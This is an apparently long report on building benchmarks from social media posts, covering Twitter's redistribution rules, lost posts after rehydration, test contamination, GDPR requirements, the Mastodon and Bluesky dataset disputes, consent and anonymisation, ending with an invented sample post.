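Researchers once shared tweets in bulk. Petrović, Osborne and Lavrenko (2010) released 97 million posts as *The Edinburgh Twitter Corpus*. In 2011, someone asked a linguistics forum, *What are some resources that I can use to gather Twitter data*, and reported that the corpus was apparently no longer available because Twitter had changed its terms. This account is second-hand, but other researchers describe similar losses at the time.

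Freelon, who had used data from the archiving service TwapperKeeper, dates Twitter's ban on public distribution to 20 March 2011. BuzzFeed News also gave 2011 in *How Twitter Gets in the Way of Research*, then corrected the article because the clause was older. The most likely explanation is that Twitter began to enforce a rule it already had. Ian Soboroff, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), told BuzzFeed News that Twitter had contacted several researchers who were trying to share tweets and told them to stop.

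Tweets2011, a collection for testing search systems at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), covered about 16 million tweets from a two-week period. Twitter donated the identifiers. Participants signed an agreement with NIST, received lists of tweet IDs, and downloaded the tweets with an open-source program. Soboroff (2011), one of the organisers, warned when he announced the collection that participants could not share the tweets themselves. One reason for this arrangement, according to Ounis et al. (2011), is that users can delete their tweets or restrict them to followers at any time.

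The approach worked well at first. Ounis et al. report that 59 groups took part, and McCreadie (2012) reports that the method still worked as tweets disappeared. But it relied on Twitter's cooperation and on a program that avoided the API's rate limits by collecting ordinary web pages. X's current terms prohibit that kind of scraping.

Downloading tweets this way was also too slow for much larger collections. Sequiera and Lin (2017) recount that TREC tried two ways around the ban on redistribution. From 2013, participants searched a collection on the organisers' server instead of downloading it. According to the website for *Building a Microblog Corpus for Search Result Diversification*, that collection contains 291,922,201 tweets and the service is "not always up". Hosting a benchmark avoids redistributing the posts, but researchers can use it only while the host keeps it running.

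Twitter later gave academics more freedom to share IDs. TRACE's *Twitter*, a guide to research transparency, quotes an older policy that let them distribute any number of tweet IDs for non-commercial research without Twitter's approval for each project. That policy asked developers to make "all reasonable efforts" to delete tweets that had disappeared, whereas the current one says they "must" do so.

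*An archive and corpus of Twitter/X's policies for Tweet redistribution 2006-2023* (Golland, Recker and Schwalbach, 2025) compiles Twitter's redistribution terms from 2006 to November 2023 and scores each version for strictness. Researchers can use it to check which rules applied when they collected their data. A team that still uses the API also has to follow the current policy, which X can change without notice.

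### Why rehydration fails

Rehydration, or downloading posts again by their Post IDs, recovers only the posts that the platform still makes available. A post may be missing because its author deleted it or made the account private, or because the platform suspended the account. Researchers rehydrating the dataset may not be able to tell which.

Price is now a further obstacle to rehydration. Assenmacher and colleagues report that academics could once retrieve up to 10 million tweets a month for free. In April 2023, Twitter's Basic plan cost $100 a month and allowed 10,000 tweets a month. At that rate, rehydrating all the ID-only abusive-language datasets in their review would have cost $4,500 and taken 45 months.

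For *Implications of construction decisions in keyword-based networks*, Nevin, Pileggi and colleagues (2025) were working with 11,358,559 tweets by members of parliament in several countries. They had rehydrated the first 10,000 when the price change made the rest unaffordable, so they had to abandon most of the dataset. Under the April 2023 plan, the full dataset would have cost about $113,600 and taken almost 95 years, compared with two months under the old free allowance.

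In that check, 8,616 of the 10,000 tweets were still available. Other collections have lost far more:

| Collection | Time of check | Still available |
|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 tweets in the parliamentary dataset | April 2023 | 86% |
| Random tweets from 2020 | October 2021 | 61% |
| Tweets about the QAnon conspiracy theory | October 2021 | 15% |
| 12 abusive-language datasets, median | 2022–2023 | 69% of all posts; 54% of harmful posts |
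| 19 datasets of automated accounts, median | 2022–2023 | 75% of all accounts; 64% of automated ones |

The middle two rows of tweets come from *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (Elmas, 2023). Elmas took an archive that had saved tweets as people posted them and tried to download the same tweets again. The parliamentary figure is probably higher than it would be for a general collection, because politicians post to be read and have reasons to leave their posts online.

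Missing posts matter less if they resemble the ones that remain. According to Elmas, earlier research on 30 collections of tweets about events found that 80% of tweets remained on average and that the surviving text was largely representative. But in Elmas's own results for controversial topics, posts on themes that right-leaning users promoted were more likely to disappear, so the remaining data leaned further left. Account suspensions were the main cause, though users' own deletions also contributed.

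These findings are compatible, because platforms have little reason to suspend people for discussing a sports final. A benchmark for guessing emojis might lose a third of its posts without changing much, but a hate speech benchmark tends to lose the hateful posts that models are meant to detect.

Missing posts sometimes become available again. Assenmacher and colleagues rehydrated the abusive-language datasets in early 2022 and again in March 2023. In between, 11,859 tweets disappeared and 5,343 missing ones came back, possibly because Twitter had reinstated banned accounts. A team that downloads a benchmark later may therefore have some posts that an earlier team could not get.

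### What missing posts do to a score

Suppose a benchmark originally had 10,000 posts and 8,616 are still available. A system labels 80% of those correctly, or about 6,893, but nobody knows how it would have done on the 1,384 missing posts.

The system's score on the original benchmark would be 68.9% (6,893 out of 10,000) if it had got all the missing posts wrong, and 82.8% if it had got them all right. In general, if a share *s* of the posts survives and the system scores *a* on them, its original score lies between *s* × *a* and *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*), a range as wide as the share of posts lost. At the median survival rate for abusive-language datasets, 69%, a score of 80% on the surviving posts could mean an original score anywhere from 55.2% to 86.2%.

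The extremes are unlikely, and if posts disappeared at random the true figure would be close to 80%. But a team that scores 80% on the surviving posts can't claim to have beaten an older system that scored 78% on all of them. It would need to run both systems on the same posts.

Losing a larger share of one class of posts than another can raise a system's score even when it has learned nothing. In one large dataset that Assenmacher and colleagues checked, 39% of the harmful posts and 61% of the others remained. At those rates, a test set of 1,000 abusive posts and 3,000 ordinary ones would shrink to 390 and 1,830. The accuracy of a program that labels every post "not abusive" would rise from 75% to 82.4%.

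Teams can make results easier to compare after posts are deleted by reporting which Post IDs they recovered, as Assenmacher and colleagues advise, and by publishing their system's answer for each item. A later team can then recalculate the old score on the posts that both teams had. TRACE suggests publishing a hash of the original dataset, a short code computed from its contents, so that others can check whether their rehydrated copy matches. A single hash shows only whether the whole file is identical, so one deleted post makes the check fail.

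### Deleting posts or keeping the test fixed

Someone who posted about a failing marriage may delete the post because their partner has found the account. If a benchmark has copied the post, deleting it no longer protects them. Researchers rarely ask people for permission to use their posts, so deleting a post may be the only control its author has. European privacy law can also give people a right to have their data erased. Documenting the Now's *Tweets and Deletes*, a post about social media archives, observes that when archives share only IDs, the author or Twitter decides what disappears.

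Honouring deletions also reduces statistical precision only slightly. On a test of 5,000 posts, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points. If 14% of the posts disappeared at random, the margin would rise to about 1.2 points.

But posts often don't disappear at random, and every change to a fixed test makes published results harder to check. Missing posts also weren't always removed by choice of their authors. When a platform suspends an account for abuse, it may remove the evidence that researchers need to study the abuse and how well software detects it. Assenmacher and colleagues therefore argue that researchers need to weigh the right to be forgotten against transparency, especially on subjects of great public importance.

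For an advice forum, respecting deletions should take priority over keeping the dataset complete. The posts are intimate, and the team can replace a deleted post about a family quarrel with a similar one. The case for keeping a complete copy is much stronger for politicians' statements or organised manipulation, provided that only people who need to check the research can access it. A benchmark builder who can't tell why a personal post disappeared should assume that its author removed it.

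A hosted test resolves much of the conflict. The builder can record whether each system answered each item correctly, delete a post when its author does, and recalculate every system's score on the remaining items. The scores stay comparable, and the builder doesn't need to keep the deleted text. The test may still become easier or less varied, because some kinds of post are more likely to be deleted than others.

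Sharing only post IDs protects Reddit users less than it appears to, because anyone with one of the old archives can still look up a post after its author has deleted it.

### What research teams chose in 2026

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) includes the text of 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and immigration, labelled for enthymemes (arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated). The tweets came from an earlier dataset whose builders had removed personal information and released no tweet or author IDs, so the tweets could not be rehydrated. Pastor and Oostdijk acknowledge that X restricts redistribution, but consider that removing the identifiers greatly reduces the privacy risk.

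They also maintain that nobody can trace the texts back to accounts. This is too confident, because a search for the exact words could find any tweet that is still online. Without the IDs, it is also harder to respect deletions, since neither the team nor the dataset's users can easily check whether an author has removed a tweet. The release carries a CC BY 4.0 licence, which can cover only the team's annotations.

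In *Friends as Sensors*, Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues (2026) studied about 58 million tweets from around the 2024 US election. They released the records without text, profiles or links, and replaced each identifier with a salted hash, a code computed from the identifier and an added value. If the team keeps that value secret, outsiders can't easily recover the identifier. The records still contain the timing, engagement and news-quality data used in the analyses, and the team supplies code that reproduces every figure in the paper. This works well for studying how news spreads, but a language benchmark needs the text.

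Wang, Reiter and colleagues (2026) were more cautious still in *Beyond Accuracy*, which analysed 79,286 posts and comments about machine translation from Reddit, Facebook, Bluesky and Mastodon. An AI model sorted the posts by community, such as translators or language learners, and the team found it correct on 82% of a manually checked sample. They released no post texts or user identifiers, only aggregated statistics and short examples. This protects the people who wrote the posts well, but it means nobody outside the team can find and correct the remaining labelling errors.

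Builders can also combine forms of release. Schafer, Duskin and colleagues (2024) published tweet IDs and pseudonymised user IDs for *ElectionRumors2022*, a dataset of 1.81 million tweets about election rumours. They offered the full data on reasonable request because Twitter had ended free API access for research. They argue that users can still withdraw a tweet by deleting it, because nobody can then rehydrate it. That is true of the public file, but it applies to the full data only if the team also deletes the tweet from its own copy. X ordinarily limits sharing to 1.5 million Post IDs per recipient within 30 days, so giving one recipient the whole dataset in that time would depend on the academic exception.

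Of these approaches, only publishing the text or supplying it on request lets another team test a new language system without going back to the platform. Gated access or a hosted test would suit the invented advice benchmark better than a public file. Reddit Post IDs would help only users who have Reddit's approval for API access or already have an archive.

### How test posts end up in training data

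ELEPHANT, a test that Cheng and colleagues built partly from r/AmITheAsshole posts, is public on GitHub. Anyone can rerun the test, but crawlers that gather training text for AI companies can also collect it.

If a model's training data includes a test item together with its label, the model may reproduce the label from memory, and its score then overstates its ability. Researchers call this contamination. Outsiders often can't confirm it because many companies do not disclose their training data.

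Restricting access to the benchmark can't undo earlier exposure. Reddit posts were public before anyone put them in a test, so a model may already have trained on the original pages or an old archive. For r/AmITheAsshole, the model may also have seen the answer, because the forum's verdict appears in the comments under the post. The hypothetical team has more to gain from restricting access, because it writes its own labels, which nobody else has until the team releases them.

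Gated access stops ordinary crawlers, and its conditions can forbid recipients to repost the data or train models on it, but one careless recipient can still put the whole benchmark online. The conditions should also require anyone testing a commercial chatbot to use a service that does not train on customers' inputs. Hosted tests need the same rule, although the labels can stay on the builder's server. Publishing Post IDs with labels also gives some protection, because a crawler that collects the file gets the labels without the text of the posts.

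Some benchmark builders include a canary string, a unique sequence of random characters, in every file so that AI developers can search for it and exclude those files from training. A model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on at least one of the files. The string doesn't keep the posts out of training data if a developer doesn't search for it or if someone copies the posts without it.

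The advice team could also publish a few hundred examples, ideally from authors who have agreed, and keep the rest on a server. If the two groups are equally difficult and a chatbot does much better on the published examples, they were probably in its training data.

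## Whether a public post is free to use: privacy law and consent

Researchers often justify using social media posts on the ground that the posts are public. That means only that anyone can read them. It doesn't settle whether a post is personal, meaning that it relates to someone people could identify, or whether that person has consented to this particular use. The three vary independently:

| Material | Public? | Personal? | Consent? |
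|---|---|---|---|
| A Reddit post about the writer's divorce | Yes | Yes | No |
| A diary that a volunteer gives to a closed study | No | Yes | Yes |
| The number of posts on a large forum each day | Yes | No | Nobody to ask |
| A donated post about the writer's debts and her brother's | Yes | Yes, for both | From the writer only |

European privacy law applies to posts that contain personal data, and only a few of its rules depend on whether a post is public. Consent is one of several ways to make a use lawful, so a dataset can be lawful and still anger the people in it.

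### The argument from publicity

The claim that researchers may use a post because it is public rests on four premises:

1. Anyone can read the post.
2. Its author chose to let anyone read it.
3. People who let anyone read a text accept whatever others do with it.
4. Research does nothing to the author that an ordinary reader could not do.

The first premise is true of the advice forum in the invented case. The second is true only in a limited sense, because people choose a public setting with a particular audience in mind. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya, in *Privacy in Public?*, point out that an online record preserves the words but not their context, such as the fact that a post was a joke to a friend from someone who had three followers at the time. The choice to post publicly was also made only by the writer, and not by other people the post describes, such as a husband whose wife writes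 about his drinking.

Most of the argument depends on the third premise, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum rejects in her theory of contextual integrity. In her view, people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and a later use that breaks those norms can violate their privacy even if the information was never secret. The norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and on what terms it is shared. For example, if a patient tells a doctor about a drinking problem to get treatment, the doctor would break those norms by telling the patient's employer.

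Someone who describes a quarrel on an advice forum is asking strangers for help, and can delete the post afterwards. Once the post is in a benchmark, researchers and chatbot companies can use it for a different purpose, and the writer has no reliable way to withdraw it.

The norms of these forums may be looser than this suggests. The rules of r/AmITheAsshole state that posts are "for more than just submitters" and ask people to allow 48 hours of discussion. Reagle (2023) notes in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* that YouTube had more than 22,000 videos reading out or reacting to the forum's stories. People who post there can expect some retelling, but this is weaker support for keeping a story after its writer has deleted it.

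Under Nissenbaum's theory, a new use can also improve on the old norms if it serves the purposes of the setting. A test that detects when chatbots give harmful relationship advice could help the people who seek such advice. This is a good reason to run the test but a weaker reason to publish the posts, because a hosted test would have the same benefit without releasing them.

The fourth premise fails once researchers combine posts. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya cite a 2013 study that used Facebook likes from 58,000 volunteers to predict their sexual orientation with 88% accuracy and their political party with 85%. A benchmark with one post per author reveals much less, but one that groups many posts by account may reveal things the account holders never stated.

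### What users expect

Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed Twitter users about research and published the results in 2018. They recruited people in July 2016 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and received 368 valid responses. Their published analysis covers the 268 respondents who mainly used public accounts.

Of these, 61% had not known that researchers sometimes use tweets, and 65% thought researchers should not be able to do so without permission. But only about a fifth were uncomfortable with the general idea of research on tweets. If a university researcher asked to use one of their tweets, 53% said they would agree, 14% said they would refuse and the rest said it would depend. Many people seem to object more to not being asked than to the research itself.

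Their discomfort varied widely with the details:

| If researchers used a tweet of theirs and... | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| analysed it with millions of others | 21% |
| quoted it anonymously in a paper | 26% |
| analysed it with a few dozen others | 47% |
| quoted it with their account name | 56% |
| they had since deleted it | 64% |
| never informed them | 67% |

The advice benchmark has features from both ends of this table, because it would hold thousands of posts without account names but the team has not told any of the authors. The survey is only a rough guide to these authors' views. Nearly all the respondents were American, and they had volunteered for paid tasks. They answered six years before ChatGPT's release, and no question covered a permanent test set for commercial chatbots.

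Reagle's evidence is closer to the invented case, because he studied r/Advice, r/AmITheAsshole and r/relationship_advice. In August 2022 he checked posts from the previous March and found that authors had deleted 48% of those on the three advice forums, 32% on a group of mental health and addiction forums, and 20% on technology forums. Most deletions came within the first day or week, and after about a month there were only a few a day.

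Reagle also interviewed 30 people, most of whom had recently deleted a post. Ten had deleted posts because they feared exposure, often because anyone who clicked on their username could see the post beside everything else they had written. Nine had done so because they already had their answer. The others who gave a reason had changed their minds or felt attacked. Most of those who discussed archives had not known that deleted posts could survive in them, but 16 of 23 were unconcerned, usually because nobody could easily link the post to them. Only about 7% of the people he contacted replied, and those most anxious about exposure may have been the least likely to answer a stranger.

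Reagle advises researchers to give people time to delete their posts before using them. For the advice team, this means waiting at least a month and then checking that each post is still up. The team should also check the comments, because a program on r/AmITheAsshole immediately copies each new post into a comment, without the username. Downloading the comments can therefore bring in a story that its author has deleted.

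Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya treat deleting or hiding a post as an implied opt-out. When they tried to retrieve samples of tweets they had collected about the 2020 US presidential election, only 54% were still accessible. Users had deleted 22% and made another 4% inaccessible by protecting or deactivating their accounts. A further 20% were inaccessible because Twitter had suspended the accounts, which doesn't show what the users wanted.

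### Why European law covers public posts

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, with no exception for information that is already public. A username can be enough to identify someone, and removing it may not help if a search for the post's wording leads back to the account. Data fall outside the GDPR only when nobody can identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used. Oh and colleagues think social media data can hardly ever meet this standard.

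They also write that the GDPR applies to the data of anyone in the EU, wherever the researcher works, which slightly overstates its reach. For an organisation based outside the EU, the GDPR applies if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour. Following accounts over time looks like monitoring, but it is less clear whether a single download of 5,000 posts by an American university counts. The GDPR does apply to a university in the EU, even if Americans wrote all the posts it collects.

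### Pseudonymised posts after EDPS v SRB

Benchmark builders often replace usernames with codes before they share data. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the CJEU considered whether such data remain personal.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could link the codes to people. The SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters about Deloitte. A lower EU court annulled that decision in 2023, and the EDPS appealed.

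The CJEU overturned the lower court's judgment and made three points that matter to dataset builders:

- A person's opinion necessarily relates to that person. Regulators do not have to examine its content, purpose or effects to establish the link.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone. They may not be personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned.
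- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the organisation that collects the data can identify them, not on whether the recipient can.

The second point is of limited use for benchmarks. Deloitte could not look up the comments on a public website, but anyone who downloads a Reddit benchmark can paste a sentence into a search engine. The posts therefore probably remain personal data for the recipient too, even if the builder has replaced usernames with codes. The ruling could help with word counts or numerical features that cannot be traced to a post. The third point concerned comments that people had sent directly to the SRB, but the same reasoning suggests that a team holding usernames does not avoid its duty to notify users by removing the names before release.

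In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if someone else can. The proposal would also define scientific research in a way that allows for commercial aims, and confirm that developing AI can be a legitimate interest. In February 2026 the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, urged legislators to reject the new definition of personal data. Builders must follow the existing rules until the European Parliament and the Council agree on a text and it takes effect. Even then, the proposed definition would make little difference for posts that anyone can find by searching for their wording.

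### A legal basis for the university and the company

Anyone who processes personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. A public university normally relies on a task in the public interest, which must have a basis in law, such as the university's charter. University College London, an example given by Oh and colleagues, describes its public task as "facilitating and carrying out research in any field" and counts most privately funded research as part of it.

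A company usually relies on legitimate interests instead. It must identify a lawful interest, which can be commercial, show that it needs the data for that interest, and weigh the interest against the rights of the people concerned. A chatbot company that downloads the advice benchmark must do this for its own use, because it cannot rely on the university's public task.

Both bases require the processing to be necessary. The advice team would have to explain why it could not use posts written for the study or donated by their authors. It would also have to justify each step separately. Reading and labelling real posts may be necessary to measure how chatbots handle real problems. Publishing the posts openly is harder to justify when gated access or a hosted test would allow the same comparison.

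Consent is another possible basis. In *Legal Issues Related to the use of Twitter Data in Language Research*, Kamocki, Hannesschläger and colleagues suggest that a user's choice of a public setting could count as consent to research, because an average user should know that researchers use public tweets. This argument is weak because the GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed. A privacy setting does not specify a particular project, and most people in Fiesler and Proferes's survey did not know about such research. Kamocki and colleagues make a stronger case when they recommend that researchers stop using tweets that users have since restricted.

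### Sensitive subjects

Article 9 of the GDPR adds a second test for data that reveal a person's health, sex life, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or trade union membership. The article forbids using such data unless one of its exceptions applies.

The category is broad. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the CJEU held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation and therefore fell under Article 9. A post that mentions "my wife" can reveal the same about its author. The advice team should assume that many of its 5,000 posts contain sensitive data, including posts that never name an illness or a belief.

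One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". Kamocki and colleagues think researchers can rely on this exception for public tweets. An EDPB taskforce on ChatGPT took a stricter view, in a passage reproduced by Oh and colleagues. It wrote that public access alone is not enough, and that the person must have intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to reach the general public. In a 2023 case about Meta, the CJEU similarly asked whether users had knowingly chosen settings that opened their data to an unlimited number of people.

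A politician who announces her religion on X plainly meets this test. Someone who describes his depression on an open forum might meet it too, since he knew strangers would read the post, but using a throwaway account suggests that he did not want the public to connect the illness with him. The exception can't cover what he writes about his sister's depression, because she would have to make that public herself.

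The research exception in Article 9(2)(j) is therefore safer for a university. It requires safeguards and a basis in EU or national law, so the team has to read its own country's statute, which can determine whether a benchmark may be published. For example, under the research provision of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, researchers may publish personal data only with consent or when publication is indispensable for presenting findings about contemporary history. Separate state laws usually govern German state universities, so a team at one would need to check its state's law for a similar limit.

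### Notice, objection and erasure

People keep their rights when a researcher has a legal basis, but the GDPR relaxes several of them for research:

| Right | Ordinary rule | Exemption for research |
|---|---|---|
| Notice (Article 14) | Tell people within a month of obtaining their data from elsewhere | If notice is impossible, needs disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the research |
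| Objection (Article 21) | Stop unless there are compelling grounds to continue | If the research is necessary for a public-interest task |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Delete on request in certain cases, such as after a successful objection | If deletion would make the research impossible or seriously impair it |
| Access and correction (Articles 15 and 16) | Provide a copy and correct errors | Only if EU or national law provides one under Article 89 |

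Article 89 also requires safeguards in return, such as collecting no more data than the research needs and using pseudonyms where possible.

Researchers commonly claim that notifying each author would take disproportionate effort. Guidelines quoted by Oh and colleagues require researchers to weigh that effort against the effect on the people concerned, document the result and always publish a notice. A web page is the only realistic option for millions of posts, but the claim of disproportionate effort is weaker for 5,000. Reagle found that Reddit allowed him to send one message every 40 seconds, so a program could contact 5,000 authors in about 56 hours. Many authors, particularly those with throwaway accounts, would never see the message, and Reddit might treat it as spam. The team could still try messaging a small batch before claiming that individual notice is impractical.

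The team could also rarely rely on the exemption for cases where erasure would seriously impair the research, because removing one post from a test of 5,000 has almost no effect on the scores. Article 17 also requires an organisation that has made data public to take reasonable steps to tell others using the data about the request. The team can write to every recipient if access is gated, but after a public release it doesn't know who they are.

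The team has to find a post to act on a request about it, so it should keep the Post IDs in a separate, secure file. It should also offer a contact address that people can use without revealing their real names.

### PETLP as a working method

Oh and colleagues designed PETLP (privacy-by-design, extract, transform, load and present) to apply these rules in the order researchers work. "Load" means storing the data. The framework centres on a data protection impact assessment, which is a written account of what the processing involves, whether it is necessary and how to reduce its risks. The GDPR requires one before high-risk processing. Regulators list nine warning signs of high risk, and a project with two usually needs an assessment. The advice benchmark has at least two, because it contains highly personal information and some of the people in it are vulnerable.

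Their worked example is a doctoral student who wants to compare political discussion in 100,000 Reddit posts and train a model to classify it. Before collecting anything, the student starts the assessment, relies on public interest as the legal basis, and records that political opinions are sensitive data. The student collects the posts through Reddit's API, keeps no usernames, and publishes a notice on the university's website. The posts stay on encrypted servers in the EU for at most five years, and only the student and a supervisor can open them. Before the analysis, the student removes names from the text, rounds dates to the week, and replaces the Post IDs with codes.

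The student then publishes statistics, methods and paraphrased examples, asks Reddit for permission to release the model, and keeps the posts private. A benchmark builder can follow every step except keeping the posts private, since other teams need them to run the test. PETLP is a good guide to collecting and analysing posts, but the advice team would need its own justification for releasing them. The team's assessment should explain why paraphrases would not work and why recipients need copies of the text.

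### The contrast with the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR. Federal research rules often don't require ethics review for research on public posts, and state privacy laws mostly regulate businesses. California's law excludes much of the information that people have made public themselves. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya note that it also exempts some public-interest research from deletion requests, but only if people gave informed consent.

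An American university can therefore often release a benchmark that a European one could not. But the people in the posts have the same reasons to object either way, and the next two disputes show how they can get a dataset removed without going to court.

### The Mastodon dataset

Mastodon is a social network of independently run servers, called instances, each with its own rules. In *Mastodon Content Warnings* (2019), Zignani, Quadri and colleagues at the University of Milan collected more than five million posts as data for detecting inappropriate content. They took their labels from Mastodon's content warnings, which hide a post behind a short description until the reader clicks. They put the posts in Harvard's Dataverse repository under CC0, which gives up copyright.

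Forty-four administrators, scholars and users from the Mastodon community (2020) signed an open letter, dated 20 January, against the paper. Harvard had already removed the dataset before that date. The signatories wanted the paper retracted, the remaining copies deleted and a public apology issued.

Their most serious charge was that users could be identified. The researchers said they had fully anonymised users by hashing the account identifiers. But each record also contained the post's web address, which included the username and led to the original post, and the paper printed an example.

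The signatories also objected to how the researchers had collected the posts. Scholar Social, an instance with 10,487 posts in the dataset, required researchers to submit their plans and ethics approval before collecting data without users' individual consent. The letter added that the researchers had overlooked Mastodon's "unlisted" setting, which keeps a post out of public timelines but leaves it readable at its address. CC0 was also the wrong licence, because the posts belonged to their authors.

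The labels were also wrong, because Mastodon users put content warnings on politics, illness, food, film spoilers and the punchlines of jokes. The word "cauliflower" was prominent in the paper's picture of inappropriate vocabulary. Someone who knew the community could have caught this error and the privacy failures. Asking users about a planned dataset can therefore protect them and improve the benchmark.

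The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which had published the paper, retracted it in November 2022, nearly three years after the letter. According to its *Statement of Removal* (2022), collecting and releasing the data had violated terms of service and privacy law. The university's ethics committee had found breaches of Articles 5 and 89 of the GDPR because the printed example identified a user. Since this finding came from a committee rather than a regulator or a court, and concerned one person's username in a figure, it does not establish that every dataset of public posts is unlawful.

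Researchers still handled Mastodon data inconsistently after the case. A 2025 analysis of 29 studies that used Mastodon data found that researchers generally knew about the instances' policies but often did not follow them.

### The Bluesky dataset

The second dispute is harder for researchers to dismiss, because the dataset's builder did not have to get around any barrier. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, broadcasts its public posts in a stream that any program can read. In November 2024 Daniel van Strien, who worked at Hugging Face, used the stream to collect one million posts and published them on the company's site. The suggested uses included training and testing language models. Each record contained a post's text and a permanent identifier for its account.

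The news site 404 Media reported on the dataset, and Bluesky users protested angrily. Many had recently left X, and Bluesky had just promised not to train generative AI on their posts. The promise covered only the company's own actions, but users could easily have thought it applied to the whole network. Van Strien removed the data within about a day, apologised, and acknowledged that he had violated principles of transparency and consent.

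Other people soon uploaded larger collections, including one of about two million posts, and some apparently did so to provoke the protesters. The builder most willing to listen had withdrawn his dataset while copies from less scrupulous people stayed online, so defenders of open data can fairly ask what the protest achieved. But the fact that others can easily copy a post does not give a researcher permission to do so, and a university or company that publishes a dataset makes the practice look more acceptable.

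Bluesky said it could not enforce users' wishes outside its own systems. In 2025 it proposed a setting that would let users state whether they allow uses such as AI training. Like robots.txt, the setting would rely on others to respect it, but dataset builders could at least learn an author's wishes without sending a message.

### Asking first

The Community Archive avoids the main objection to both datasets because the people who wrote its posts donated them. Duderstadt and colleagues tell donors in a privacy policy that anyone will be able to see their posts and likes, and that people may use them to fine-tune language models. They also warn that others could draw conclusions about donors' psychology or target them with fraudulent messages. Donors can leave out their likes or choose a range of dates. The project does not upload private messages, email addresses or deleted posts.

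This is much more informative than a platform's public setting. Donors can also withdraw later, but not from copies others have already downloaded under the archive's MIT licence. Their consent is meaningful if they understand this limit at the start.

The drawback is that the sample is narrow. The team acknowledges that the owners of the archive's 244 accounts may be unusually technical or belong to particular communities. The new words that spread among them include "rlhf", a method of training AI models, and "jhanas", a set of Buddhist meditative states. A test of everyday advice built from these posts would mostly measure how well chatbots understand one narrow group of X users.

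Builders could also pay people to write new posts. In *Donate or Create?*, Bagdon, Combs and colleagues (2025) compared this with donation. They recruited people in the UK and Ireland and collected 2,507 posts, each with text and an image, labelled by their authors for emotion. More people declined after reading the instructions when asked for real posts than when asked to write new ones, and those who declined to donate often mentioned privacy. The two groups also differed in age and in how many were students.

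The new posts were longer than the donated ones and described more stereotypical events, which made them easier to classify. On a scale where 1 is perfect, models that used both text and images scored about 0.6 on the new posts and 0.4 on the donated ones. The kind of post used for training made little difference. Bagdon and colleagues therefore recommend new posts for training and genuine posts for testing, so a benchmark would still need genuine posts.

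The advice team could also ask people for consent to use their existing posts, but few would answer. If 7% replied, as in Reagle's study, and all of them agreed, the team would have to contact more than 71,000 people to obtain 5,000 posts. Those who agreed would probably have less painful stories and fewer reasons to hide.

How much this matters depends on what the benchmark is for. A builder who claims that a score represents Reddit users in general needs a broad sample. The advice team wants to know whether chatbots approve of bad behaviour, and it could find out from a few hundred varied, donated stories. It could then check the result privately on a larger set of posts used under the research exemptions. If chatbots did equally well on both sets, the team could publish the donated one with some confidence. Otherwise, the difference in scores would show how far the volunteers' stories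 had skewed the result.

### People who never agreed

Consent from the author does not cover anyone else in the post. The codes that replace account names in the Community Archive do not protect a friend whom a donor identifies by first name or by describing an event. The list of newly popular words in Duderstadt and colleagues' paper includes several that appear to be account names. Donors also upload lists of their followers, who had no say. Bagdon and colleagues are more cautious and share their donated posts only for research, on request, partly because other people may appear in them.

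The problem is worse on advice forums, where posts are often mainly about someone other than the poster. A woman who asks whether to leave her husband may describe his illness, debts and affair, and the post gives only her side of the story. He has the same rights under the GDPR as she does, including the right to object, but he can't use them if he doesn't know the post exists.

The team can't solve this by asking him, because contacting him would reveal that his wife had written about their marriage, and in an abusive relationship that could put her in danger. That risk makes the exemption from individual notice much easier to justify for him than for authors. The team should instead leave out posts that depend on another person's secret, especially a child's or a patient's, and accept removal requests from anyone who recognises themselves in the remaining posts.

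## Removing identifying content from posts

A dataset builder with a lawful basis for using a post should still remove whatever identifies people before anyone outside the team reads it. Usernames are easy to delete, but details that identify someone only in combination are harder to find. The wording of the post is the hardest problem, because searching for a sentence from it may lead to the original post.

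### What identifies the person behind a post

Direct identifiers, such as usernames, real names, email addresses and phone numbers, each identify a person or account on their own. Indirect identifiers, such as a job, a town or a date of birth, may each fit thousands of people but together fit only one. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a test of anonymisation tools, cites an older finding that zip code, date of birth and gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans.

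A post's wording can identify the person who wrote it. A sentence of fifteen words is usually unique, so a search can find the original post even after the benchmark's builder has deleted every name.

### The usual filter, applied to one post

Suppose the advice team has collected this invented post:

> I (34F) am the only vet in Ellerwick. My brother Tomasz borrowed £6,000 from me in March and lost it on a greyhound called Biscuit Tin. u/quaylight told me last time to ask for it back, so I did, at Mum's 70th on 12 April, and he threw her cake in the harbour. The local paper even ran it (link). Now he wants to move in. If you've been through this, text me on 07700 900142 or write to hness at example dot org. Am I wrong to say no?

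The record also holds the account name, the Post ID, the forum and the exact time of posting.

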